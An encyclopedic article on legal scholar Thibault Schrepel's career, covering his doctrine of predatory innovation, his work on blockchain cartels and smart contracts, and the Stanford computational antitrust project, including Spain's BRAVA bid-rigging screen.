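# Thibault Schrepel: from digital antitrust to artificial intelligence

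## Legal training and a doctorate on predatory innovation in France (to 2018)

Thibault Schrepel is a French legal scholar who works on competition law and digital technology. As of December 2026, he is an associate professor of law at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. His VU Amsterdam profile, *dr. Thibault Schrepel, LLM*, also lists a faculty affiliation with Stanford University since August 2020 and an adjunct professorship of law since January 2026 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus. Stanford Law School's profile, *Thibault Schrepel*, instead lists him as a non-residential fellow at CodeX, the university's centre for legal informatics. He founded CodeX's Computational Antitrust project and the online publication Network Law Review.

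### Competition law in brief

Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, protects rivalry between firms. It bans cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and lets authorities block mergers that would leave too little competition. It also restricts what a firm can do when it is powerful enough to harm competition on its own. In the European Union, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids such a firm to abuse its dominant position, though dominance itself is lawful. The American counterpart is Section 2 of the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court has held that a firm violates it if the firm has monopoly power and gained or kept that power willfully rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident.

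Both provisions work ex post, meaning that an authority or court decides whether a firm's conduct was unlawful after it has occurred. Ex ante rules, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, impose duties on large platforms in advance. When judging past conduct, authorities and courts can make type I errors, by condemning harmless conduct, or type II errors, by allowing harmful conduct. Much of the argument over Schrepel's thesis is about which error courts should fear more when a dominant firm redesigns a product.

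### The doctorate

Public information about Schrepel's education is limited. His VU profile lists an LL.M., a one-year master of laws, but doesn't name the university that granted it or list an earlier law degree. More is known about his doctorate, which he prepared at the DANTE law laboratory of the Université de Versailles Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, within Université Paris-Saclay. The thesis was titled *L'innovation prédatrice sur les marchés des nouvelles technologies* ("Predatory innovation in new-technology markets"), and its subtitle describes it as a comparison of European and North American law.

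*Petit précis sur l’« innovation prédatrice » à l’usage des dirigeants d’entreprises* (Schrepel, 2017), a guide for company managers, dates his doctoral thesis to 2017 in its bibliography. Schrepel signed the guide "Docteur en droit" when it appeared that spring, so he had defended the thesis by then. Neither the bibliography nor his VU profile gives the exact day of the defence or names the supervisor. He had been running a competition-law website, Le Concurrentialiste, since 2012.

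### What the thesis calls predatory innovation

Schrepel compares predatory innovation to predatory pricing. Competition is supposed to lower prices, yet the law condemns certain price cuts as predatory because a dominant firm uses them to destroy the competition that produced low prices. He thinks some product changes work the same way. *From Microsoft to Google* (Schrepel, 2017) defines the practice as changing a product's technical features in order to weaken competition or remove it altogether. Such changes stop a rival's technology from working with the dominant firm's, or make it work worse.

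The definition is Schrepel's own, but he traces the first theoretical work on the idea to the 1970s. He notes that neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice had decided a case under the name "predatory innovation". The US Federal Trade Commission was one of the few authorities to use the term, in its case against the chipmaker Intel. The Commission alleged that Intel had redesigned its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, so that the resulting software ran slower on processors made by its rival AMD. Intel settled in 2010.

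The managers' guide describes two forms of predatory innovation. The first occurs when a firm that started with an open platform shuts out a particular competitor, for example by barring a rival phone maker from selling apps in its store. Schrepel accepts that competition law does not question a firm's initial choice between an open platform and a closed one, such as Apple's iOS. The second form is changing a product's technical design by deleting a function, altering one to break compatibility, or adding a dummy function that forces rivals to follow obsolete standards. His example is a computer maker that adopts a bulkier, less effective charging connector only to make other companies' chargers incompatible.

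Schrepel's definition excludes wholly new products. He reasons that a new product adds to what consumers can buy, so it must be lawful even if it takes sales from a rival. But two of the cases he relies on concern a new IBM computer model and a new Kodak camera, and he treats both as modifications of a product line. A defendant would surely call them new products, and the definition offers little help in deciding which description is right.

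The comparison with predatory pricing also has limits. A predatory pricer traditionally takes losses first and hopes to recover them once competitors have gone. Breaking compatibility usually costs the dominant firm little or nothing in the short run, so looking for losses will not reveal it. It is also harder to detect because prices are public, while a company's reasons for changing its software are not. Schrepel expects most cases to surface only when competitors complain.

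Predatory innovation differs from disruptive innovation, Clayton Christensen's name for innovations that make complicated products simple and can displace a company or a whole industry. Predatory innovation is an offence, and Schrepel concedes that the name is "an abuse of language" because the conduct only looks like innovation. He would call it predatory non-innovation if "predatory innovation" had not already caught on.

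Schrepel says predatory innovation occurs daily, and points out that every software update is an opportunity for it. He cites more than 550 articles about compatibility on the news site TechCrunch, but this is weak support, because an incompatibility reported in the press need not involve a dominant firm or any wish to exclude competitors. He admits in the English article that the frequency of predatory innovation is hard to study.

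The stronger argument for a separate legal category comes from how courts classify the cases. In *Predatory Innovation*, the English companion article from 2018, Schrepel observes that courts mostly treat them as "technological tying", where tying means making customers who want one product take another with it. A judge who applies that label asks whether two products belong together, when the harm may lie in a few lines of code that disable a competitor.

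### Apple, RealNetworks and four different tests

Apple's iTunes updates show how the choice of legal test can matter. Apple launched the iPod music player in 2001 and its online music store in 2003. Songs from the store carried FairPlay, digital rights management software that restricted copying and playback. In July 2004 a competitor, RealNetworks, released Harmony, which imitated FairPlay so that songs from RealNetworks' own store would play on iPods. That October, iTunes 4.7 changed the encryption and Harmony stopped working. RealNetworks restored compatibility, but iTunes 7.0 removed it again in September 2006.

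The plaintiffs in the Apple case were iPod buyers, although the managers' guide names RealNetworks. Knowledge at Wharton's *the competition question and the apple antitrust case* describes a class action seeking $350 million for eight million consumers. Apple answered that it had strengthened FairPlay against hacking, as its contracts with record labels required. The other side pointed out that work on the new FairPlay had begun a month after Apple refused RealNetworks a licence, and that Apple's share of online music sales had fallen below 70% for the first time after Harmony appeared.

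A judge following *Transamerica v. IBM* (1979) would have weighed all of this. IBM had changed the connections on its 370 computer so that other firms' peripherals, such as printers, no longer fitted. The federal trial court asked whether the design was unreasonably anticompetitive, considering its effects on competitors and consumers, the creativity involved and IBM's intent. It found for IBM, but Schrepel complains that it did not explain what "reasonable" meant. Under this approach, the suspicious timing would count against Apple and the better security would count in its favour, but neither would have a fixed weight.

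*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) offers a more structured method. Microsoft had built its browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows. The appeals court looked separately at three design choices: removing the means to uninstall the browser, overriding the user's choice of another browser in some situations, and arranging the code so that deleting certain browser files caused faults. The plaintiffs first had to show harm to competition, and Microsoft then had to justify the choice. Microsoft offered no justification for the first and third choices and lost on both. It gave technical reasons for the override and won on that choice because the plaintiffs had not shown a greater harm. Under this method, Apple would have to justify blocking Harmony separately from the rest of iTunes' design, and it could lose even if the blocking had a real security benefit, provided the harm to competition was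 greater.

*HDC Medical v. Minntech* (2007) is much more favorable to defendants. Minntech dominated the market for machines that clean dialysis filters for reuse. It altered an absorption mechanism and a bar-code system in ways that kept out HDC's products, and said the changes improved dilution and record-keeping. The court would condemn a redesign only if its sole purpose was to eliminate competition, and HDC could not show that Minntech's reasons were false. On Schrepel's reading, even a tiny economic justification is enough, so Apple's security argument would very probably pass.

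The iPod courts set the bar even lower. In 2011 a federal court in California upheld iTunes 4.7 as a real improvement, noting that the plaintiffs' expert agreed the new FairPlay was harder to hack. The court followed *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco*, a 2010 appeals decision that refused to balance a genuine improvement against its harm to competition. The 7.0 update went to a jury in December 2014. The plaintiffs wanted jurors to consider two pieces of verification code separately from the rest of the update. The court feared that talk of code would confuse the jurors, so it asked them only whether the updates in iTunes 7.0 were "genuine product improvements", and they said yes.

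Suppose an update adds video playback and, in unrelated code, blocks a competitor's songs. Under the question put to the iPod jury, the video feature could excuse the block. Under *HDC*, the company needs a reason for the block itself, though a slight one is enough. Under *Microsoft*, a court could find even a good reason insufficient, and under *IBM* it would also weigh intent. A company planning such an update could not know how a court would judge it, and this legal uncertainty is the main practical complaint in Schrepel's work on the subject.

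### The "enhanced no economic sense" test

Schrepel set out his remedy in a 2018 article for the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law, building on the "no economic sense" test that the antitrust economist and lawyer Gregory Werden had defended. Under that test, conduct is unlawful if it makes economic sense for the firm only because it tends to eliminate or restrict competition, even if the firm lost no money. The court judges the conduct by what the firm knew when it acted, so unexpected profits or harm do not change the verdict.

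The original test has an obvious gap. A firm can bundle a small real improvement with a large act of exclusion and defend the package. Schrepel's enhanced version takes the package apart where that is possible:

1. Does the practice tend to reduce or eliminate competition? If not, it is lawful.
2. Does it benefit the dominant firm solely because of that tendency? If so, it is unlawful.
3. If it has mixed effects, can the court separate the modifications and their justifications from one another? If not, the whole is lawful.
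4. If it can, the court allows each change that makes economic sense for other reasons and condemns those that only restrict competition.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the third step. In the first, a firm drops compatibility with competitors and cites a new geolocation feature as the justification. It loses because the feature did not require the change. In the second, a firm replaces Bluetooth with Wi-Fi to make its product faster. It wins, even if every rival device uses Bluetooth, because the speed and the incompatibility come from the same decision.

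Schrepel then reran nine disputes through the test, assuming in each that the conduct did tend to restrict competition.

| Case | Outcome | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (1979) | Lawful | Lawful |
| Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak (1979) | Lawful | Unlawful |
| C.R. Bard v. M3 Systems (1998) | Unlawful | Lawful |
| United States v. Microsoft (2001) | Two browser choices unlawful, the override lawful | Same two unlawful, no finding on the override |
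| European Commission v. Microsoft (2004) | Unlawful | Lawful |
| HDC Medical v. Minntech (2007) | Lawful | Lawful |
| Intel (2010) | Settlement | No finding |
| Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco (2010) | Lawful | Lawful |
| iPod iTunes (2011 and 2014) | Lawful | No finding |

Kodak's 1972 pocket camera did not work with Berkey's products, but the appeals court treated the camera's improvements as justifying its whole design. Schrepel answers that Kodak never showed why a smaller camera had to be incompatible. He disagrees, however, with the European Commission's decision against Microsoft, which fined the company €497 million, in part for building Windows Media Player into Windows. He calls the decision a type I error because the built-in player saved users time and money and did not prevent them from installing another.

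The test was supposed to clear up the litigation, but it produced "no finding" for iTunes, its most recent example, because the expert testimony on whether Apple could have improved security without cutting off Harmony remained under seal. Schrepel is inconsistent about Microsoft's browser override, describing an acquittal in one passage and too little information in another. The missing evidence is partly excusable, since a court could order disclosure and a scholar cannot. But Schrepel also describes a decision process "free of judicial errors", and nine reruns by the test's own inventor cannot establish that.

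### Can judges second-guess product design?

Many antitrust scholars doubt that courts should attempt this. In *Debunking Predatory Innovation* (1983), Sidak thought a workable rule would be even harder to formulate than one for predatory pricing, because it would have to balance more public policies. The economist Gilbert (2007) examined several tests and expected them to produce false positives that discourage useful research. He could accept something close to a sham test, which condemns only fake innovation, even though it would let some harmful redesigns escape. Others would make product changes lawful per se, with no inquiry into their effects.

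Schrepel shares the fear of type I errors, or wrongful convictions, and calls avoiding them a priority, especially in technology markets, where firms become dominant quickly. But he thinks per se legality avoids them by letting real offenders go unpunished. He argues in libertarian terms that a principle of non-aggression, which protects companies that follow the rules from judges, should also protect them from unlawful attack by competitors.

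Schrepel's longer reply, in the NYU article, is that judges would have less to do under the test than critics suppose. The firm would explain each change, and the judge would check whether the explanation applies to that change, without balancing benefits against harms or guessing at executives' motives. This should be easier with software than it was with cameras, since source code is readable and individual lines have identifiable purposes. For expert evidence, he proposes a filter modelled on *Daubert*, the Supreme Court decision that requires scientific testimony to rest on recognized methods. If code would confuse a jury, as the iPod court feared, the judge could study it beforehand and frame a better question.

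This answers part of the objection. Reading code may show what a line does. But to decide whether an engineer could have achieved the same security without affecting Harmony, a court would have to assess a product nobody built. Schrepel says judges should not punish a firm for failing to choose a less anticompetitive design. Yet he faults the American court in Microsoft for not asking whether Windows could have offered the same functions with another browser, which looks very much like asking about a less anticompetitive design.

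The economist Steven Salop has a different criticism. He worries that changes that please consumers today may lock them in later. Schrepel replies that this requires several unlikely conditions, including near-total monopoly power, stable market shares and a presence in both the main product and the products that connect to it. He expects new technology to free consumers in fast-moving markets. But Apple sold both the player and the songs, and had held over 70% of online music sales, so at least some of the conditions do occur together. If an improvement and the exclusion cannot be separated, his test treats the exclusion as lawful however much damage it does. Schrepel accepts that damage to protect investment in new products.

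Bruylant, a Brussels publisher, published Schrepel's book on the subject, *L'innovation predatrice en droit de la concurrence* (Schrepel, 2018). In a notice, Schrepel (2018) advertised it as 661 pages of declarations of love to competition law, in French. The economist Philippe Aghion, who wrote the preface, thought that Europe's obsession with competition sometimes discouraged innovation, while North America could neglect competition in the name of innovation. He valued Schrepel's concept because it distinguished firms that innovate to escape competition from firms that raise barriers to entry "under the guise of innovation".

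## Utrecht, Harvard and the work on blockchain (2018 to 2021)

After his doctorate, Schrepel became an assistant professor at Utrecht University School of Law in the Netherlands. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society, lists him as a faculty associate and gives his subject at Utrecht as economic law. He held the Harvard affiliation alongside his Utrecht post. In Paris, he was an associate researcher at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and an invited professor at Sciences Po.

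The dates are approximate. A notice of a prize he won in 2018 mentions only Paris 1, so he probably joined Utrecht later. The byline of *Blockchain Code Can Fill In When Antitrust Law Fails* (Schrepel, 2020), a June opinion piece, still gives his Harvard title, but a July 2020 biography at Stanford Law School calls him an alumnus of the Berkman centre. He was still at Utrecht in February 2021 and had moved to VU Amsterdam by 15 October, when he gave an interview to the podcast STLR Conversations (2021).

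According to a conference biography at Stanford Law School, Schrepel also served on the scientific board of France's Superior Audiovisual Council, the broadcasting regulator, and was a blockchain expert appointed to the World Economic Forum and the World Bank. The biography gives no dates for these roles and doesn't describe the work.

The prize was the Academic Excellence award of Global Competition Review, a trade publication. It recognized a contribution made in 2017, before any of the blockchain papers. When Schrepel asked his readers for their votes, he told them that the committee had cited an article on predatory innovation. LSE's *Dr Pablo Ibáñez Colomo nominated for Academic Excellence* also asked for votes for its nominee, so popularity played some part. Earlier winners include Herbert Hovenkamp and Steven Salop, according to Network Law Review's *Thibault Schrepel wins the “Academic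 Excellence Award”*.

### The blockchain antitrust paradox

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers. New entries go into a block, and each block contains a code calculated from the previous one, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to alter every later block too. A consensus mechanism determines which entries the network accepts. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, computers race to solve a puzzle and the winner adds the next block. Under proof of stake, a participant's chance of adding it grows with the number of tokens they hold.

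Anyone can read a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, where users appear as strings of characters instead of names. On a private blockchain, the owners decide who may read or add entries, and can sometimes delete entries. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically, for example by releasing a payment once a courier records a delivery.

Schrepel presented his first work on blockchain at an OECD hearing in June 2018. He posted the working paper days later, and the Georgetown Law Technology Review published it in May 2019. *Is Blockchain the Death of Antitrust Law?* (Schrepel, 2019) deals with unilateral conduct, meaning what one powerful firm does alone. He expected more abuses on private blockchains, because somebody controls them and could, for instance, change the rules to exclude a competitor. On public blockchains, he thought authorities would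 struggle to detect an abuse or identify who was responsible.

He advised authorities against the "blockchain excuse", his term for using their unfamiliarity with the technology as a reason to over-regulate it. He also advised them to adopt "regulatory infiltration", a "law is code" approach in which they would apply part of competition law by working with the people who write blockchain software instead of only threatening them. The paradox in the paper's subtitle is that competition law depends on central courts and agencies, while blockchain is supposed to work without any central authority. Schrepel still thought that markets on a blockchain would need competition law.

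### How a smart contract could hold a cartel together

Schrepel next turned from single firms to cartels in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019). Some cartels could form around a blockchain itself, among the miners who add blocks, the core developers or the largest token holders. He rated this risk as low where chance largely decides who adds the next block and higher where wealth does, so he considered proof of work safer than proof of stake. That rating is hard to reconcile with his own finding that seven groups of miners validated more than 85% of Bitcoin transactions in 2017.

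Other cartels could use a blockchain to fix prices in an ordinary market. In a hypothetical example, three firms each earn €4 million a month if they compete and €10 million if they agree on a high price. If one of them secretly undercuts that price, it earns €15 million and the others earn €5 million each.

Cheating therefore brings in an extra €5 million a month until the others notice. They can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement, so their usual threat is a price war that takes everyone back to €4 million. Suppose they need three months to notice and the war lasts two. The cheat gains €15 million, then loses €12 million, and comes out €3 million ahead. The war also costs each loyal firm €12 million, which makes the threat less believable.

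Now each firm deposits tokens worth €10 million in a smart contract and connects its sales records to the blockchain. At the end of each month, the program compares prices. It takes €8 million from any firm that undercut the agreed price and pays €4 million to each of the other two.

| One month's profit (invented figures) | Cheat | Each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | €10 million | €10 million |
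| One firm cheats, no smart contract | €15 million | €5 million |
| One firm cheats, smart contract fines it | €7 million | €9 million |

Cheating now costs the firm €3 million, and nobody has to start a price war. Schrepel calls the underlying change the "visibility effect", in which cartel members can watch each other more closely and so trust the agreement more. In game theory, a cartel is normally a non-cooperative game because its members cannot make binding promises, but a smart contract could let them do so.

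The result depends on the program receiving the real prices. If it missed half of all cheating, the average fine would be €4 million, less than the €5 million gain, and cheating would be profitable again. With these numbers, the program has to detect more than five cases in eight to deter cheating. A firm could avoid detection by reporting the agreed price and giving its customers a secret rebate. Schrepel partly addresses this in one scenario by treating a rise of more than 30% in a firm's sales as a sign of hidden discounts, though sales can also rise because a product is good.

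It is also uncertain how many cartels this would save. Schrepel writes in one place that about half of cartels collapse from internal conflict, and in another that only 12% end by themselves, mostly through disagreements. He takes both figures from the same survey of cartel research. If the lower figure is right, better policing among members would prolong far fewer cartels.

### Why an agency would struggle

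Competition agencies rely heavily on leniency, which offers immunity or a lower fine to a cartel member that confesses and supplies evidence. According to OECD figures that Schrepel quotes, leniency applications lead to between 45% and 55% of detected cartel cases in countries such as Canada and Germany, and up to 80% in the EU. In the example, a firm has less reason to confess, because the contract has already compensated it for any cheating. On a private blockchain, it may also have little evidence to offer, since the organizer can let each member see only part of the record.

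An agency that investigates without an informant faces what Schrepel calls the "opacity effect". Outsiders see coded entries without names, or don't know that a private blockchain exists. Because the program handles the fines and payments, the firms also write fewer of the emails and meeting notes that investigators usually look for. Even after an agency finds the cartel, it may be unable to have the data removed from a public blockchain, and competitors could keep using it. On a private blockchain, the members could write a contract that lets them leave and destroys the evidence.

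Agencies can partly overcome these obstacles. Schrepel acknowledges that the cartel's high prices still show up in the market, and he advises agencies to screen industries for suspicious pricing instead of waiting for confessions. Agencies can also raid offices and seize the keys that connect a firm to its entries. On a public blockchain, investigators would then have a record that the cartel could not easily erase. An agency can also stop the cartel without stopping the program, by fining the firms and ordering them to set their own prices.

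Schrepel is surprisingly relaxed about a fall in leniency applications because he thinks smart contracts would also end cartels, by letting members leave as soon as trust breaks down. But a cartel that dissolves quietly keeps its profits, and its customers never learn that they overpaid. He concedes in a footnote that European damages claims based on an authority's earlier decision would probably disappear in such cases.

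Other researchers had proposed giving regulators their own access point on the blockchain, or making users' real identities recoverable. Schrepel rejected such measures because he thought they would either be ineffective or destroy what makes the technology useful. He preferred that agencies hire software developers, ask firms in questionnaires which blockchains they use, and concentrate on the riskiest designs.

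### Real cases

Schrepel's blockchain cartels are hypothetical, and his statistics on how cartels survive come from conventional cartels. *Blockchain Technology*, a 2020 article by practitioners, noted that blockchain adoption was far from universal, and it mostly discussed potential antitrust problems. *Antitrust Enforcement Needs an Upgrade to Combat Digital Tacit Collusion*, a note from the law firm Constantine Cannon, reported that courts were already hearing claims of anticompetitive conduct involving blockchains, but described the treatment of smart contracts as unknown.

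One early lawsuit, United American Corp. v. Bitmain, accused a mining company and others of combining their computing power to take control of the Bitcoin Cash network in 2018. A federal court in Florida dismissed it in 2021. The dispute was about control of a blockchain, not a smart contract that fixed the price of ordinary goods. The shortage of cases leaves Schrepel's forecast of more numerous and more profitable cartels untested, but it doesn't refute him, since under his theory these cartels would be hard to find.

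### Blockchain as an ally of competition law

In *Blockchain Code as Antitrust*, Schrepel and Vitalik Buterin argued that if code can make the members of a cartel trust each other, it can do the same for honest traders. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts. The two posted a first version of the paper in May 2020 and finished the text in February 2021. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal put it online in April 2023.

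*Blockchain Code as Antitrust* (Schrepel and Buterin, 2021) begins with situations that the law does not reach. Hostile countries may refuse to enforce each other's judgments, some governments ignore their own legal limits, and many cartels go undetected. Suppose a buyer and a seller live in two hostile countries. Whoever performs first risks losing the goods or the money, so they may not trade. A smart contract that holds the payment until delivery removes much of that risk, so the sale can go ahead without a court to enforce it.

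So far the program does the job of contract law. The link to competition law is decentralization, which here means that people in a market can make their own decisions without taking orders from whoever holds economic power. Competition law allows a product to dominate if it won through open competition, and blockchain communities accept this too. A well-designed public blockchain keeps that competition open because nobody owns the base layer. No company can suddenly change the terms for everyone who builds on it, as Twitter did in 2018 when it removed features that outside apps relied on.

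Under the proposal, both sides would give something up. Agencies would act against "artificial" centralization, meaning control that did not result from competition, and tolerate features inherent to the technology. They would offer sandboxes, which are supervised trials with relaxed rules, and later safe harbors, which give similar protection with no limit on time or scale. Developers would keep their systems decentralized even when this slows growth, and would help investigators. If developers choose confrontation, Schrepel and Buterin say the law must confront them and win.

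They want agencies to tolerate the publication of information, among other features. Yet Schrepel's 2019 article explained that published prices help competitors coordinate, and that an EU court had found that even one firm's disclosure could count as collusion. A safe harbor would need to distinguish useful openness from price signalling, and the short commentary does not explain how.

Schrepel and Buterin admit that more trade would include more illegal trade, including price-fixing, but conclude that the benefits would be greater. Their figures for the benefits are consultants' forecasts, such as Bain & Company's estimate of $1.1 trillion in additional world trade by 2026, and they do not estimate the harm from extra cartels. A base layer without an owner also cannot stop sellers from fixing prices on top of it, and Schrepel and Buterin accept that some abuses would remain. Buterin had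 an obvious interest in legal protection for public blockchains, though they disclose in the paper that he co-founded Ethereum.

Blaszczyk (2024) continued the discussion in *Trustless Trust*, proposing a "blockchain antitrust synthesis" that would recognize online communities' own pro-competitive actions while preserving the rule of law.

### The download rankings

According to biographies of Schrepel, including his VU Amsterdam profile, these three papers were the most downloaded antitrust articles of 2018, 2019 and 2020 on SSRN, a repository of working papers. The rankings come from Schrepel's own publication, the Revue Concurrentialiste, whose archive is now on the Network Law Review's website. Other organizations, such as the research centre ICLE, repeated them.

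Network Law Review's *The world's most downloaded antitrust articles of 2018* gives the first paper 2,741 downloads, only 107 more than an article on employers' market power. Its lists for 2019 and 2020 put the collusion paper first with 3,473 and the paper with Buterin first with 2,783, when the runner-up had 1,471. SSRN displays download counts publicly, so Schrepel's role doesn't make the figures false, but his publication chose which papers qualified. For 2017, it counted English articles that were new to SSRN, mainly about antitrust and due to appear in academic law journals, according to Competition Policy International's *Top 10 most downloaded antitrust articles of 2017*.

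Downloads show that a paper attracted attention, but not whether people read it, agreed with it or used it in a case. A fashionable subject, a famous co-author and a large mailing list all increase downloads, and a paper posted in January has longer to collect them than one posted in November. The collusion paper was posted on 25 January 2019, while the Buterin paper ranked first for its year despite appearing in May.

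### *Blockchain + Antitrust*

Edward Elgar published Schrepel's second book, *Blockchain + Antitrust*, on 30 September 2021. Schrepel explained that the plus sign stood for cooperation between law and technology rather than confrontation. The book brings together the arguments of the papers and adds a theory of who should be held responsible for a blockchain that no company owns. He proposes that the law recognize a "blockchain nucleus", a legal fiction that would give competition law something to act on where the usual concept of a firm does not fit.

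Ben Evans, a researcher at the University of East Anglia, called the book "essential and timely reading" in SCL's *Book Review* (2022), but had several objections. He found that Schrepel discussed the aims of American antitrust at length but reduced the EU's to an extract from one judgment. Evans also expected controversy over "futarchic governance", Schrepel's preferred way of making decisions on a blockchain. In a futarchy, people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them.

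Evans's sharpest complaint was about energy. The book relies heavily on Ethereum, which then used proof of work and consumed as much energy as a medium-sized country. Evans wanted proof that switching to proof of stake would solve the problem without weakening the system. Ethereum made the switch in September 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%. But Schrepel had judged in 2019 that proof of stake carries a greater risk of collusion among the people who validate transactions.

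## VU Amsterdam, Stanford CodeX and computational antitrust (2020 to 2026)

Schrepel moved in 2021 to VU Amsterdam, where he works in the law faculty's Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute. He was an associate professor by early 2022, when he and Teodora Groza, then a doctoral student at Sciences Po, surveyed competition agencies for *The Adoption of Computational Antitrust by Agencies*.

His Stanford affiliation is older than his Amsterdam post. His Stanford Law School profile lists him as a non-residential fellow, but the project's *Our Team* page and VU Amsterdam both list him as a "Faculty Affiliate".

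He was also a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society. The institute's *Dr. Thibault Schrepel, LL.M* mentions plans for a symposium and an online event but gives no dates. He co-created the Dynamic Competition Initiative, which focuses on competition through innovation. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank, calls him an affiliated scholar in *Thibault Schrepel on Computational Antitrust*.

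Schrepel declared that he received no outside funding for the article that introduced his Stanford project, Stanford Computational Antitrust. The project's *About Computational Antitrust* adds that it neither receives nor seeks private support. These statements don't cover his other affiliations.

### The 2021 proposal

The project began in January 2021 with *Computational Antitrust: An Introduction and Research Agenda* (Schrepel, 2021). In it, Schrepel numbers the periods of competition law like software versions. Antitrust 1.0 began in 1890 with the Sherman Act, which lawyers applied by interpreting its text. Antitrust 2.0 came in the early 1960s with the Chicago School, which brought in more economics. Antitrust 3.0 dates from the early 2010s, when agencies turned to the digital economy. Schrepel thought it incomplete because agencies talked a great deal about technology companies but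 used little technology themselves. Computational antitrust would fill this gap by using methods such as machine learning and network analysis to automate procedures and improve analysis.

The numbering in "Antitrust 3.0" simplifies the history, since Schrepel himself notes that agencies have simulated mergers on computers since the mid-1990s. Still, in *From Theory to Tech*, Ruiz-Tagle (2025) took up the idea as a hypothesis worth exploring. Ruiz-Tagle is a former deputy head of the anti-cartel division at Chile's competition agency and contributes to the Stanford project.

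Schrepel's proposals for detecting infringements start from the decline in leniency applications, which fell in Europe from 46 in 2014 to 24 in 2016. His work on blockchain had given him reasons to expect even fewer confessions. He wanted agencies to look for cartels themselves, by screening markets for suspicious patterns and scanning companies' internal documents for signs of illegal intent. Under his proposals, companies could also run a planned practice through software trained on competition law and learn the legal risk almost immediately.

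Merger review poses a different problem, because an agency must decide every notified case by a deadline. The European Commission examined more than 2.7 million documents when Bayer bought Monsanto. The Commission also depends on the information companies send, and in 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about its purchase of WhatsApp. Schrepel suggested a system in which companies would send specified data in real time and could see how the agency had interpreted it. Storing the data on a blockchain would prevent later tampering, but it would not have solved the Facebook problem, because the information was already misleading when Facebook submitted it.

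Schrepel was more confident in using computational tools to evaluate past policies than to predict how new ones would work. After fining a company, for example, an agency could automatically collect market data to check whether the penalty had worked. Simulations could help lawmakers estimate the effects of a new rule, but he doubted that any program could capture enough of the economy to justify ex ante regulation. He also suggested that faster enforcement would reduce the need for such regulation.

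The Google Shopping case doesn't support that last argument. Schrepel cites it because computational tools let the Commission study 1.7 billion search queries, but the investigation lasted from 2010 to 2017 and the appeals continued until 2024.

### The project at Stanford

The project publishes a journal and a yearly report in which agencies describe their own tools. It also holds conferences and produces a podcast. *A Year in Review* (Schrepel, 2025) reports that the journal published two new articles in 2025, one of them a computational analysis of Lina Khan's legacy as head of the US Federal Trade Commission. The podcast released eight episodes that year, mostly about the work of national agencies.

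In April 2026, Stanford Computational Antitrust (2026) offered to help agencies turn their past decisions into searchable systems. As a demonstration, Schrepel had built one from the European Commission's competition decisions since 1977. It displays them as a network, with lines between doctrinally linked decisions.

Fifty agencies, including the US Justice Department, were joining the project at the start, according to a New York Times item that ICLE reproduced. VU now puts the number at over 80. Far fewer report on their work in any given year. Agencies sent 26 contributions for Schrepel and Groza's second report in 2023, 16 for *Computational Antitrust Within Agencies* (2024), and 25 and 30 for the next two editions. CodeX (2025) called the edition with 25 the largest so far, although the 2023 report had 26.

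The project presented its fifth report at the French competition authority in September 2026. Stanford Computational Antitrust's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026) highlights that agencies had begun using language models in case work and were now running their own experiments on algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software helps firms avoid competing. Schrepel and Ribera Martinez (2026), in *Computational Antitrust Worldwide*, add that agencies were also publishing error rates, which they had almost never done before.

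### How Spain's BRAVA looks for rigged bids

Bid rigging is a form of cartel in which firms that should be competing for a contract, often a public one, agree who will win. The other firms stay away or submit "cover bids" that they expect to lose. Since 2023, Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, has used BRAVA, the Bid Rigging Algorithm for Vigilance in Antitrust, to search for such agreements. The CNMC's president described the system at a United Nations conference in July 2025, in a presentation published as *Investigative Techniques and Digital Tools in a Modern Enforcement World* (Fernandez, 2025).

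The CNMC has downloaded records from Spain's central procurement platform since 2015. It can learn little from winning prices alone, so it wrote software that extracts the losing bids from the documents attached to each tender, as it explained in a 2022 note to the OECD. It also adds official financial information about the bidders. Fernandez counts over 4.3 million contracts in the database, while CodeX reports more than seven million tenders. The two figures may measure different things, but neither source explains the gap.

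The CNMC trains BRAVA by supervised learning on past cases of known collusion. The model checks new bids for similar features and classifies each as probably collusive or probably competitive. It also maps connections between firms, bids and individuals.

Fernandez doesn't list the model's variables. One variable that agencies use in bid-rigging screens is relative distance, usually the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the losing bids. If four firms bid €1.00 million, €1.10 million, €1.11 million and €1.12 million, the gap is €100,000 and the standard deviation is €10,000, so the ratio is 10. If the losing bids were instead €1.03 million, €1.09 million and €1.15 million, the ratio would be 0.5.

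A high ratio is suspicious because firms making cover bids need to stay safely above the chosen winner but have no reason to undercut each other. A cartel that knew about the measure could spread out its losing bids. Schrepel expected this kind of problem in 2021, writing that some companies would feed misleading data to agencies' models.

When BRAVA flags a bid, two techniques called LIME and SHAP help investigators see why. LIME makes small changes to the bid's inputs and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides BRAVA's score among the variables according to how much each contributed. An investigator might learn that the closeness of the losing bids accounted for most of the score.

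Case handlers then have to find out whether the firms actually colluded. They may carry out a dawn raid, a surprise inspection of company premises, before the CNMC's board decides whether to impose fines. A case about food supplies for hospitals, prisons and other public bodies began when officials in Madrid and Aragón reported suspicious bids. The CNMC widened the investigation by running BRAVA on other tenders to look for further patterns. It eventually found three cartels, and in 2024 it fined seven companies €3.13 million and five executives €176,100.

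Companies can challenge the CNMC's decisions before the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's National High Court. If the authority relied on BRAVA's output as evidence, judges would have to decide how much weight to give it. In 2026, Schrepel was still writing about what would happen when courts began to examine how agencies produce such evidence.

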